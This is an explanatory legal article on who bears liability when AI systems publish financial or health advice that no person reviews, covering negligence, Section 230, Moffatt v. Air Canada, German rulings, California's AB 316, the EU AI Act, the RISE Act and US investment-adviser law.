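# Who Is Liable for Harm from Automated Financial and Medical Advice

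## Automated advice, the parties behind it and the law that applies

Liability for automated advice is the legal responsibility that arises when software writes and publishes financial or health advice, no person checks it, and a reader who relies on it comes to harm. No single statute governs it, so lawyers draw on securities regulation, medical licensing, negligence, product liability, consumer protection and the law of online publishing. The people who framed those rules nearly always had a human adviser or author in mind. Much of the litigation so far is American, and courts and regulators in the UK, the European Union, Germany and Canada differ on some points.

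*Automated advice publishing* means making machine-generated financial or health advice available to the public without a person writing or reviewing each item. The definition still applies if a company's engineers choose the sources, write the instructions and test the system, as long as nobody reads the advice before the customer does.

### Forms of automated advice

Machine-written stock notes are the plainest example, and StockStream's *About Us* page describes how one site produces them. Software monitors outlets such as Reuters and Bloomberg for news, and an OpenAI model expands each story into an analysis. Other software checks the word count, formatting, duplication and whether the keywords match the source, then publishes the piece. No human editor reviews it first, and none of the listed checks compares earnings figures with the company's accounts. The page says that the AI "never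 invents information" and, further down, that its content "may contain inaccuracies".

Health advice more often takes the form of an answer to a question. Some sites run answer pages, where a reader types in a symptom and a model replies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do much the same within a longer conversation. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chatbot, the product a person uses, from the large language model underneath it, which is trained on vast amounts of text and produces the words. Different companies often supply the chatbot and the model, and many of the arguments about blame begin with this split.

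Search engines now answer questions directly as well. Google's AI Overviews put a machine-written summary above the usual results. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis in which about one claim in nine lacked support in the sources the summaries cited. An unsupported claim can still be true, so this figure is not an error rate.

A *robo-adviser* is a service that uses an algorithm to give investment advice or manage portfolios with little or no human contact. Robo-advisers predate today's chatbots and typically use a questionnaire to assign customers to portfolios.

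*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than six in ten financial services professionals believe an AI-generated error has reached client deliverables. When a professional drafts advice with AI and signs it, a client who loses money because the advice is wrong can sue the firm and rely on professional duties that existed long before AI. China's securities association applied the same principle in 2026 when it barred analysts from adopting unverified AI output. Under that principle, AI is an assistant and the analyst remains responsible for the report (Li, 2026, *AI是助手不是替身 研报责任主体仍是分析师*). DeVerna and colleagues note a similar divide in medicine, where hospital AI tools operate under licensing, malpractice and device rules, while consumer chatbots sit outside that system.

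AI-assisted articles on Seeking Alpha, an investment site, come close to automated advice publishing but fall outside it, because a contributor submitted each one and an editor reviewed it. The site has more than 60 editors who review submissions from outside contributors, according to Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*. Posts on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, go up with no prior review. The AI-assisted share of Seeking Alpha articles rose from about 1.6% to a peak of 13.5% after ChatGPT's launch, then fell steeply once the site enforced a ban in 2023. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* also reports that human-written articles raised trading volume by 15.6% in the minutes after publication, and AI-assisted ones by 8.0%.

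### How many people use it

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

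The figures for financial advice are lower. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp's summary of a Gallup study, reports that three-quarters of Americans sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those who did used AI tools, which is roughly 13 or 14% of all adults. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, which used a broader question, reported in March 2026 that 25% of adults had used AI in some way for their finances, but only 5% had made a specific investment based on it. The survey had 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the 5% is a rough estimate, but it suggests that several million Americans have done so.

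The two groups also differ in how much they trust the output. Gallup found that only 3% of Americans have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, while Pew found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful. A defendant may want to cite the Gallup figure, since claimants in some kinds of suit must show that it was reasonable to rely on the advice.

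### Two invented cases

Two cases, both invented, make the rules easier to compare.

In the stock case, a website charges 5,000 subscribers $20 a month each, or $1.2 million a year, for machine-written notes on shares. Nobody reviews the notes, and one contains an earnings figure that the model made up. A subscriber who reads it buys $50,000 of the shares and loses $20,000 when the price falls. If one subscriber in a hundred did the same, the losses would come to $1 million, most of a year's revenue.

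In the health case, a free, ad-supported website answers typed questions with a model licensed from another company. A reader reports calf pain and breathlessness, and the site answers that it is muscle strain. The reader waits two days and suffers a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that often starts in the leg. The hospital bill is $180,000.

Several differences between the cases matter legally. The stock site sent every subscriber the same note, whereas the health site's answer responded to one person's symptoms. The subscriber lost only money, while the health site's reader was physically injured. The stock site also has a contract with the person it harmed, because its subscribers pay, and the health site may not.

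### The possible defendants

The *publisher* is the business that shows readers the output under its own name, whether or not it built the model. In both hypothetical cases, the publisher is the website. It is the obvious first party to sue, but it may have the least money to pay damages.

The *model developer* is the company that built the AI model. Sometimes the same company also publishes the model's answers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Where the roles are separate, each company has reason to blame the other, and the contract between them becomes important. OpenAI's usage policies rule out using ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, which cites Law360. If the health site's licence contains a similar term, the developer will argue that the site broke it.

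A hosting platform carries material that others make, as Reddit does for WallStreetBets. On some platforms, users build the adviser itself. Character.AI lets anyone create a persona, a chatbot with a set personality, and its users have made more than 18 million of them, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). The user who built a persona could also be sued, but is usually hard to find and unlikely to have money. Pennsylvania sued only the company over "Emilie", a supposed psychiatrist, although the law firm Dechert notes that a user had created the persona.

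A claimant may also try to hold individuals liable, as well as the businesses. One could be a doctor or financial adviser who agreed to supervise the service, although neither invented case has such a person. Claimants may also sue company officers. Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of hospital care while he had blood clots. He sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to his lawyers' release, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*.

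*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case, may have the widest range of defendants so far. After her 14-year-old son's suicide, a mother sued the company that runs Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. According to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026), the judge let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component part, and kept the founders in the case on the allegation that the company was their alter ego, meaning legally indistinct from them. A supplier several steps from the chatbot's user can therefore face a suit.

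### Private claims, licensing and public enforcement

Three kinds of law can reach the same piece of advice, with different people bringing the case and different results if they win.

Private claims are suits by the injured person for compensation. The most common is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Under *negligence per se*, a claimant can sometimes prove breach of a safety statute instead of proving what reasonable care required. *Product liability* makes suppliers liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of carelessness, but whether it covers software that produces words is disputed. The *economic loss rule* is a particular obstacle for the stock claimant, because purely financial loss is usually not recoverable in negligence without a special relationship between the parties. One such relationship carries a *fiduciary duty*, a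 legal duty to act in the client's interest with care and loyalty and to disclose conflicts of interest.

Online businesses in the US also have a defence that newspapers lack. *Section 230*, a 1996 statute, stops online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Under the *material contribution* test, a service loses this protection if it helped make the content unlawful. Forums often rely on the statute, but a site whose own software composed the words has a harder time claiming its protection.

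Licensing and regulation determine who may give advice. The *regulatory perimeter* separates activities that need authorisation from those that do not. In finance, advice often falls inside or outside it depending on whether the advice is *personalised*, meaning fitted to one person's circumstances, or impersonal and addressed to all readers alike. The tool's purpose can also matter. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the remit of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. In the regulator's survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or would consider it, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

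In medicine the equivalent offence is *unlicensed practice*, which means doing, or offering to do, what the law reserves for licensed professionals. *Holding out* means presenting oneself to the public as one of them, for instance by using the title "doctor". Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act covers both. Under it a court can issue an injunction ordering a defendant to stop without proof that anyone was hurt, which separates licensing cases from private ones. An injunction would not get the reader with the embolism the $180,000 they want.

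Public enforcement is action by the state on behalf of consumers in general. In the US it usually relies on the ban on *deceptive practices*, which covers representations or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. Florida's attorney general used the ban to sue OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, in what the office called the first such suit by a state. Public enforcement overlaps with licensing, since a licensing board that goes to court is also a public authority. But private claims, licensing and public enforcement have different enough aims that one bad answer could lead to a damages claim, a licensing order and a fine.

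Most US rulings on chatbots so far come from an early stage of a case, and readers easily mistake them for verdicts. A *motion to dismiss* is a defendant's request to end a case at the outset. The court assumes that the claimant's alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim, so a ruling that lets the case continue is not a finding that any of those facts happened. The *Garcia* decision is of this kind. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, got past this stage. OpenAI won it on summary judgment, a ruling a judge makes on the evidence without a trial, as Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains.

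### The order of the questions

A lawyer handling either invented case would first ask who is responsible for words that no person wrote, because every later step needs a defendant. The lawyer would then turn to regulation and ask whether the stock notes count as investment advice, what a robo-adviser would owe its clients, and whether the health answer amounts to practising medicine or makes the software a medical device. These questions come early because the answers affect the private claim. Breach of a licensing statute may support negligence per se, and an adviser's status may create a fiduciary duty.

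In a US case, the defendant can then invoke Section 230 or the constitutional protection of free speech, either of which could end the case before anyone examines the advice. If the case survives, the claimant has to choose a claim that fits the loss, prove that the advice caused the loss, and overcome any disclaimer the site displayed. Public authorities can act at any stage, and they may be the only ones who do when each reader has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

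## Who answers for advice that no person wrote

A court cannot give judgment against software, which is not a legal person and cannot own property, appear in court or pay damages. A claimant instead sues the people and companies that built the model, put it to work or adopted its output as their own. In the health case, somebody chose the model that produced the words "muscle strain", connected it to a public page and decided that no clinician would read the answers.

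Lawyers describe the link between automated advice and those responsible for it in two ways. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on the subject, treats AI as a tool, so a court need only ask which humans or corporations should answer for the harm. SKW Schwarz's *Attribution of Knowledge and Legal Responsibility when using AI Tools* (2025), a note by a German law firm, compares the software to "virtual employees". On this view, a business that extends its reach through software should carry the risk of the software's mistakes, as it does for mistakes by its staff.

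Whether the law treats the model like an employee or as a tool matters most to a company that was careful. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even if it hired and supervised well. Software cannot be negligent, since negligence is a failing in a person's conduct. A claimant who treats the model as a tool therefore has to find fault in how the company chose, tested and monitored it.

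### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling concerns an airline ticket. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused.

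In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the claim as *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies and loses money. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including chatbots. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

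Later accounts often say Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), another staff analysis, repeats a press report saying so. The phrase is Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to, so the best-known example of a company blaming its AI is partly a paraphrase.

The decision gives clearer guidance on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot says than on how careful the company must be. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked and did not file the contract terms it relied on. Rivers found the airline careless largely because it could not explain why a customer should trust one page over another. A company with records of testing its chatbot would have a fuller defense. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because it is a small-claims decision.

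### Kiel and the later German rulings

A German case from the same month involved no chatbot and is closer to the stock case. According to *SR Legal Monitor Q4 2024*, a business-information service used software to extract facts from companies' mandatory public notices and answer search queries with them. It wrongly reported that one company lacked assets, and the company sued. The service replied that it had played no part in an automatic process.

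On 29 February 2024, the Kiel Regional Court held a service responsible for a false report that its software had produced. The service had deliberately used wrongly programmed software, presented the data as its own and expressly taken responsibility for the content. The court therefore classed it as a direct "disturber", the German term for a party that itself interferes with another's rights, rather than a platform that only gives others the means to do so. The ruling rests on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which entitles a claimant to have the interference stopped but does not provide compensation, so the case is no guide to what an investor who had traded on the false report could recover.

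The Kiel ruling left room for a company to argue that its software had no programming error. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected that defence on 12 May 2026, at least in the law on misleading advertising. *Liability for AI* (Klingebiel, 2026) describes the case, in which a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot told users that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. The court ruled that the chatbot was part of the clinic's business and not a third party, and that the clinic would be responsible even if it had trained the chatbot only on accurate data. The judgment is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

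DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) goes further than either *Moffatt* or Hamm in suggesting that, together, they are a sign that courts may be holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for what their chatbots tell customers. Moffatt had to show carelessness. The Hamm claimant, a consumer organisation, wanted an order to stop, which German competition law grants without proof of fault, although it requires fault before it awards damages.

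A company can also become responsible for a statement by adopting it as its own. In LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court barred a company from repeating a false claim that an association received state funding. An AI had produced the claim, but the court held that the company had adopted it by presenting it on its X account. Courts have disagreed about search engines. A Munich court treated an AI search summary as the operator's own content in May 2026, but days later a Berlin court declined to do so, reasoning that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). Neither invented publisher looks much like a search engine, since each offers its answers as its own service.

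A publisher might still say that it never knew an item was false. TikTok made a similar argument in Munich in January 2025, after an AI tool had reviewed and rejected a user's complaint about a fake account. The court held TikTok responsible for the outcome of that review. The law firm SKW Schwarz would go further and treat a business as knowing whatever its AI tools learn from customers, by analogy with the rule for employees.

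### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's lawmakers knew about *Moffatt* when they considered AB 316, which became California Civil Code section 1714.46 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. If the embolism patient sued in California, neither the website nor the model developer could use that defense.

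The Senate committee's staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and the Assembly committee's staff doubted that anyone in California had used it. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the point before courts spent years on it. One sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, complained that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner store.

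Under subsection (c), a defendant may still present evidence on causation (whether the AI's answer produced the injury), foreseeability (whether a reasonable company would have expected harm of this kind) and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. *Comparative fault* is the share of blame that a jury assigns to each party. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had warned that the spring 2025 version of the bill might exclude evidence on these three subjects, and TechNet feared that it would create strict liability. That fear is hard to sustain now that the statute includes subsection (c), because the claimant must still prove every element of the claim.

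A company may not argue that the model acted on its own, but it may argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen the answer, and it would use much the same evidence for both arguments. The Assembly analysis quotes an earlier staff view that the bill would rule out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably. The enacted wording suggests otherwise, since it expressly protects evidence about foreseeability.

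Anyone who publishes a language model's output knows that models make things up, so a publisher that warns readers of inaccuracies, as StockStream does, will probably struggle to argue that an invented fact was unforeseeable. A developer would have a better argument if its model had handled thousands of test questions about leg pain and breathlessness but failed on one odd phrasing.

The statute applies only in California. Texas brought in an AI law on the same day, but the law firm Baker Botts notes that it focuses on intentional misconduct. As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no American decision like *Moffatt*. Claimants elsewhere in the US must therefore rely on general principles, though Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached California's result without a statute.

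### The EU's labelling rule and editorial responsibility

European law ties responsibility to human review more directly. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, a business that uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text was machine-generated. The business is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Advice published automatically fails the first condition by definition, even if software checks its length and formatting.

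The rule now applies, despite confusion over amendments that the EU published in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies them as Regulation 2026/1744, which changed the timetable for parts of the Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that Article 50 still took effect on 2 August. The only exception was Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative systems to mark their output. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with it. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the other transparency duties were not postponed. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* warns businesses against reading the amendments as a general extension.

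It is less clear whether the article covers the two kinds of site. A stock note for 5,000 paying subscribers may count as informing the public on a matter of public interest, but a court could also see it as a private service. The health answer looks less like published text because only one reader sees it. Article 50(1) fits it better, because it requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

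A missing label alone would not entitle the subscriber to $20,000. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the limit for a small company is the lower of the two. For the stock site, with revenue of $1.2 million, that limit is $36,000. The exception may matter more in litigation than the fine, because a publisher that drops the label has to claim editorial responsibility for the text, and a claimant can then use that position against it.

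### Dividing the loss

When more than one party is at fault, the court has to decide how much each pays. Suppose a California jury in the health case assigns 60% of the fault to the website, 20% to the model developer and 20% to the reader, who waited two days despite being short of breath. Subtracting the reader's share from the $180,000 bill leaves $144,000, of which $108,000 is the website's share and $36,000 the developer's. The model gets no share because subsection (c) refers to the fault of a person or entity.

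The reader may be able to collect both sums from one defendant, because *joint and several liability* lets a claimant recover the whole amount from any responsible party. California applies this rule to economic losses such as hospital bills, while each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and distress. If the website has no money, the developer could owe the full $144,000. The developer would then have a claim against the website for the $108,000 above its own share, a right called *contribution* or, in California, equitable indemnity. In many other states, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the reader would lose the $108,000 if the website went bankrupt. Some states also award nothing to a claimant who bears half or more of the blame.

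Contracts between the companies can change these shares. Developers' standard terms usually make the business customer responsible for checking output before using it, and cap the developer's liability at an amount based on the fees paid. They often add an *indemnity*, a promise by the customer to cover claims that arise from its use of the model. Developers also give indemnities, but these mostly concern copyright. If the health site has signed terms like these, the developer could try to recover even its own $36,000 from the site. These terms do not bind the injured reader, and whether the site's own terms of use do is a separate question about disclaimers.

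A small publisher can therefore be liable for harm from AI advice and still may not recover its losses from the vendor. Baker Botts notes that the California statute stops a business from blaming the AI even if the business could see little of how the vendor's model works. The firm advises businesses to review their indemnities and liability caps, and to save test records and monitoring logs as evidence of reasonable care. German publishers have a similar problem. According to SKW Schwarz, their recovery from the AI provider depends on how reliable the tool is and what the contract says.

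### Insurance

An indemnity or a judgment is worth only what the company behind it can pay, and a small site usually relies on its insurance for that money. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies.

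The two hypothetical losses fall under different policies. General liability insurance normally covers bodily injury, so Verisk's broad exclusion could leave the health site to pay the embolism claim out of its advertising income. The stock subscriber's loss is purely financial, which general liability insurance would not normally cover anyway. The stock site would need professional liability cover, and Berkley aimed its exclusion at that kind of policy. Insurers choose whether to add these clauses, so whether either site is covered depends on the wording of its policy. Claimants have more reason to pursue the developer as more publishers go uninsured.

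### The proposed RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in the US Senate. It would protect an AI developer from civil suits over errors that occur when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or financial adviser, uses the developer's product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a *model card*, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how it intends the model to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and keep all this information current. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

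Supporters can argue that the professional is better placed than the developer to prevent the harm. A doctor can examine the patient, knows the history, holds a licence and carries malpractice insurance, while the developer sees none of the facts of the case. The documents would also help professionals judge when to distrust a tool, and developers would have a strong reason to publish them.

The case against immunity starts with errors that a careful professional could not detect. If a tool misreads one pattern of symptoms in thousands of clinics, only the developer is likely to notice the error and be able to correct it, and immunity weakens its incentive to look. Immunity can also leave patients without compensation. If a doctor reasonably relies on a tool with an undiscovered flaw and a patient is harmed, the doctor was not careless and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the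 whole loss. The publication duties do not solve this problem, because a developer can document a model thoroughly without making it accurate.

On balance, the bill's immunity makes most sense for errors that a competent professional should catch, but its text does not limit the immunity to those errors. The bill also gives no immunity to developers whose models write directly for the public, since no professional stands between the model and the reader.

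In the two invented cases, neither site can avoid liability by arguing that no person wrote the advice. The stock site published the false earnings figure under its own name and is the natural defendant for the $20,000. The health site is liable for the muscle-strain reply, and the model developer is a possible second defendant for the $180,000. RISE Act immunity would protect neither company, because no licensed professional used the model.

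## When automated financial content counts as regulated investment advice

A publisher can be the right defendant even if it broke no licensing rule. In the US, whether the stock site needed permission to sell its notes depends mainly on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Act requires people who sell investment advice to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, although smaller advisers usually register with a state instead. Anyone who meets the Act's definition of an adviser also owes clients a fiduciary duty, while a publisher outside that definition owes its readers little more than a newspaper does.

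### The American definition

Under the Act, an investment adviser is someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The advice can be given in person or in print, and issuing regular reports on securities also counts. The definition does not require a human author.

The advice has to concern securities, which include shares, bonds and investment funds. A chatbot that helps someone clear a credit card debt gives financial advice, but the Act does not cover it. Under a 1987 interpretation by the SEC's staff, a suggestion to hold more in shares and less in cash counts even if it names no company. The staff also interpreted compensation broadly, to include any economic benefit, even from someone other than the reader. A free site that earns a fee from a broker for each new customer would probably meet this test, but it is less clear whether one that only sells banner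 advertising would.

The stock site meets every part of the definition because it charges subscribers for a steady supply of reports on shares. It could avoid regulation only through an exclusion for the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

### Lowe v. SEC

The U.S. Supreme Court explained that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had run a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration because of his convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters. The main one, which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, commented on the markets and told readers which shares to buy, sell or hold. The SEC sued to stop him publishing, arguing that he was in the advice business without being registered. It did not argue that the newsletters were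 false, and there was no evidence that he had traded in the shares he wrote about.

The trial court let Lowe keep publishing but barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person. The appeals court reversed because it found no distinction in the Act between advice to one person and advice in print. It compared Lowe to a disbarred lawyer selling legal advice.

The Supreme Court sided with Lowe. The majority concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice, not to license the press. A newsletter could therefore recommend particular shares and stay outside the Act, as long as the advice was not "attuned to any specific portfolio or to any client's particular needs". The Court read "bona fide" as "genuine", so Lowe's criminal record did not disqualify his newsletters. The newsletters were also disinterested, meaning that he was not promoting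 shares in which he had a stake, and anyone could buy a copy. He had promised two issues a month and produced eight in 15 months, but the Court still considered the newsletters regular because he had not timed them to events in the market.

Five justices accepted that reading. Three others thought Lowe was an investment adviser under the Act, but agreed that he should win on free speech grounds. The interpretation of the Act that American stock newsletters now rely on was therefore less secure in 1985 than it looks today.

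Lowe had advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. The trial court ruled that he could not run one for people who wanted personalised advice, and he did not challenge that ruling, so the Supreme Court had no reason to revisit it. The ruling matters for chatbots because a chat window on a stock site looks much more like the hotline than the newsletter.

### Four ways to build the product

If the stock site sends the same note to all 5,000 subscribers, it is close to Lowe's position. Using a machine to write the note makes no obvious difference. The site is more likely to lose the exclusion over its conflicts of interest, as *SEC v. Park* (2000) shows. The SEC accused Yun Soo Oh Park, an internet stock picker known as Tokyo Joe, of recommending shares to paying subscribers while selling his own. Park replied that he was not an adviser because he gave no personalised advice. The court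 refused to dismiss the case, given allegations that his website was not bona fide. Commentary on state securities law from the Maine Legislature cites the ruling for the principle that a website gets the exclusion only if it is genuine and has a general and regular circulation. A stock site whose owners trade ahead of its notes, or take money from the companies it covers, would face the same argument.

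Timing is a less obvious weak point. Lowe's newsletters were not timed to market events, whereas news often triggers machine-written notes, as it does at StockStream. The SEC could argue that such a service resembles a tipster who sends a bulletin whenever he has a tip. That argument seems weak against a site that publishes all day on whatever companies are in the news, since a financial newspaper does the same. It would be much stronger against a site that publishes nothing for weeks and then issues an urgent note on one thinly traded share.

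The invented earnings figure raises a similar doubt, because the Court observed that nobody had accused Lowe of publishing false information. A claimant could argue that a site that makes up figures is not bona fide. But a genuine newspaper can print a wrong number, and one mistake is unlikely to make the site lose its exclusion. A publisher would be more likely to lose it if it knew its software regularly invented figures and kept selling the notes.

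The case becomes harder if subscribers enter their holdings and the site shows them only notes on those companies. The publisher can argue that every note still reads the same for everyone and that subscribers have only chosen which pages to open. The SEC can argue that a feed built from someone's holdings is tailored to a specific portfolio almost by definition. Lawyers can reasonably disagree, and the answer probably depends on the details of the design. If the holdings only determine which standard notes appear, the publisher has the better argument. If the software instead recommends selling one of two chip makers because together they make up 40% of a subscriber's portfolio, the advice itself is tailored to the reader, and the publisher has probably lost the exclusion.

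A chatbot that asks for a user's age and savings before it suggests a fund is giving regulated investment advice, because the suggestion depends on that person's needs. The Act's exclusion for publications of general circulation is also hard to apply to a reply that only one person sees. The operator could stay outside the Act by limiting the chatbot to general explanations, such as what an index fund is, but it would have to make sure the chatbot kept to them when a user pressed for a recommendation.

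An operator whose software can buy and sell in a customer's account is managing money, so it cannot rely on the publisher's exclusion. This holds even if the software follows the same strategy for every customer, because the operator's authority over the account is the deciding feature. The operator may also need to register as a broker if it takes a fee for each trade.

In all these designs, the duty to register falls first on the business that offers the service to investors. A developer that only licenses a general model to that business is not obviously advising anyone.

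### General-purpose chatbots under the American test

The legal status of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is less clear, because their developers did not build them to give investment advice, but users can describe their finances and ask what to buy. The Act contains no exclusion for general-purpose tools. It excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is solely incidental to their profession, but a software company cannot easily claim to be any of these.

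A developer's best arguments are that it is not in the business of giving investment advice and is not paid for it. Its customers pay for a tool with thousands of uses, it does not present itself as an adviser, and the user decides to raise the subject of investments. But the 1987 staff interpretation treats a person as being in the advice business if they give specific advice on more than rare and isolated occasions. A developer whose model tells large numbers of people which fund to buy would struggle to show that such advice is rare and isolated. A flat monthly fee can also include payment for advice, since the staff did not require a separate charge.

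The statute's wording supports covering these companies more strongly than their general purpose suggests. But an adviser must assess what suits each client, and a developer would struggle to do this for millions of people who mostly use its model for other things. A regulator might prefer to pursue the business that connects a model to an investment product, because its purpose and payment are easier to prove.

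### Registration for internet-only advisers

Since 1996, Congress has had smaller businesses that count as investment advisers register with states and larger ones with the SEC. Size is usually measured by the money a firm manages. Firms managing less than $25 million generally register with states, as do most managing between $25 million and $100 million. A business that only gives advice through a chatbot manages no money, so it would register with states. It might have to register in many of them, because its customers could live anywhere in the country.

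In 2002 the SEC created an exemption, Rule 203A-2(e), that lets an adviser working through an interactive website register with the SEC alone. It tightened the rule in *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024). The adviser must now have a working interactive website at all times and use it to advise more than one client on an ongoing basis. It must also advise every client exclusively through that site, whereas the old rule allowed fewer than 15 clients a year to receive advice in other ways. The changes took effect on 8 July 2024, and advisers had until 31 March 2025 to comply, according to Goodwin's *The SEC Amends the Internet Adviser Exemption* (2024). Advisers that no longer qualified and had no other basis for registering had to withdraw by 29 June 2025.

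The SEC acted because many firms were using the exemption without meeting its terms. The number of firms relying solely on the exemption rose from about 107 in December 2015 to 261 in June 2023. SEC examiners found that nearly half of the firms they inspected were ineligible, and some had no interactive website.

The exemption almost perfectly fits the chatbot that asks about age and savings, because it covers advice that software generates from personal information each client supplies through the site. It does not fit the stock site, whose uniform notes use no personal information. If the stock site lost its publisher exclusion, it would have to consider state registration rules, and its 5,000 subscribers, spread evenly, would mean 100 in each state. An adviser that would have to register in 15 or more states can use another exemption to register with the SEC instead, so the site would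 probably still end up registering with the SEC.

SEC examiners treated it as a breach of the rule when firms had staff who could expand on the website's advice. A client who doubts the software's recommendation therefore cannot call an adviser at the firm for an explanation unless the firm gives up the exemption. The rule is meant to settle which regulator is responsible, and it does not ensure that the advice is good.

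### The British perimeter

British law draws the line in a different place. The government and Parliament decide what the FCA regulates by listing the activities that need authorisation. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, describes regulated advice as a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, whereas guidance provides information or narrows the options. The same tests apply whether a firm uses AI or people to give advice.

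Britain's statutory definition of advising also matters to the stock site, because for a firm without authorisation it covers more than personal recommendations. It includes advice to investors on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Newspapers and news services are excluded unless their main purpose is to give such advice. A British tip sheet can therefore need authorisation even if it sends every subscriber the same text. Lowe's newsletter, which the US Supreme Court protected, might not have qualified for the British exclusion.

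General-purpose chatbots are the main point of dispute. The FCA separates them from tools built to give financial advice. In its March 2026 perimeter report, it explains that general-purpose tools are not set up to help people with financial advice, so their users are not receiving regulated advice. As a result, these users cannot get help from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against authorised firms, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when an authorised firm fails.

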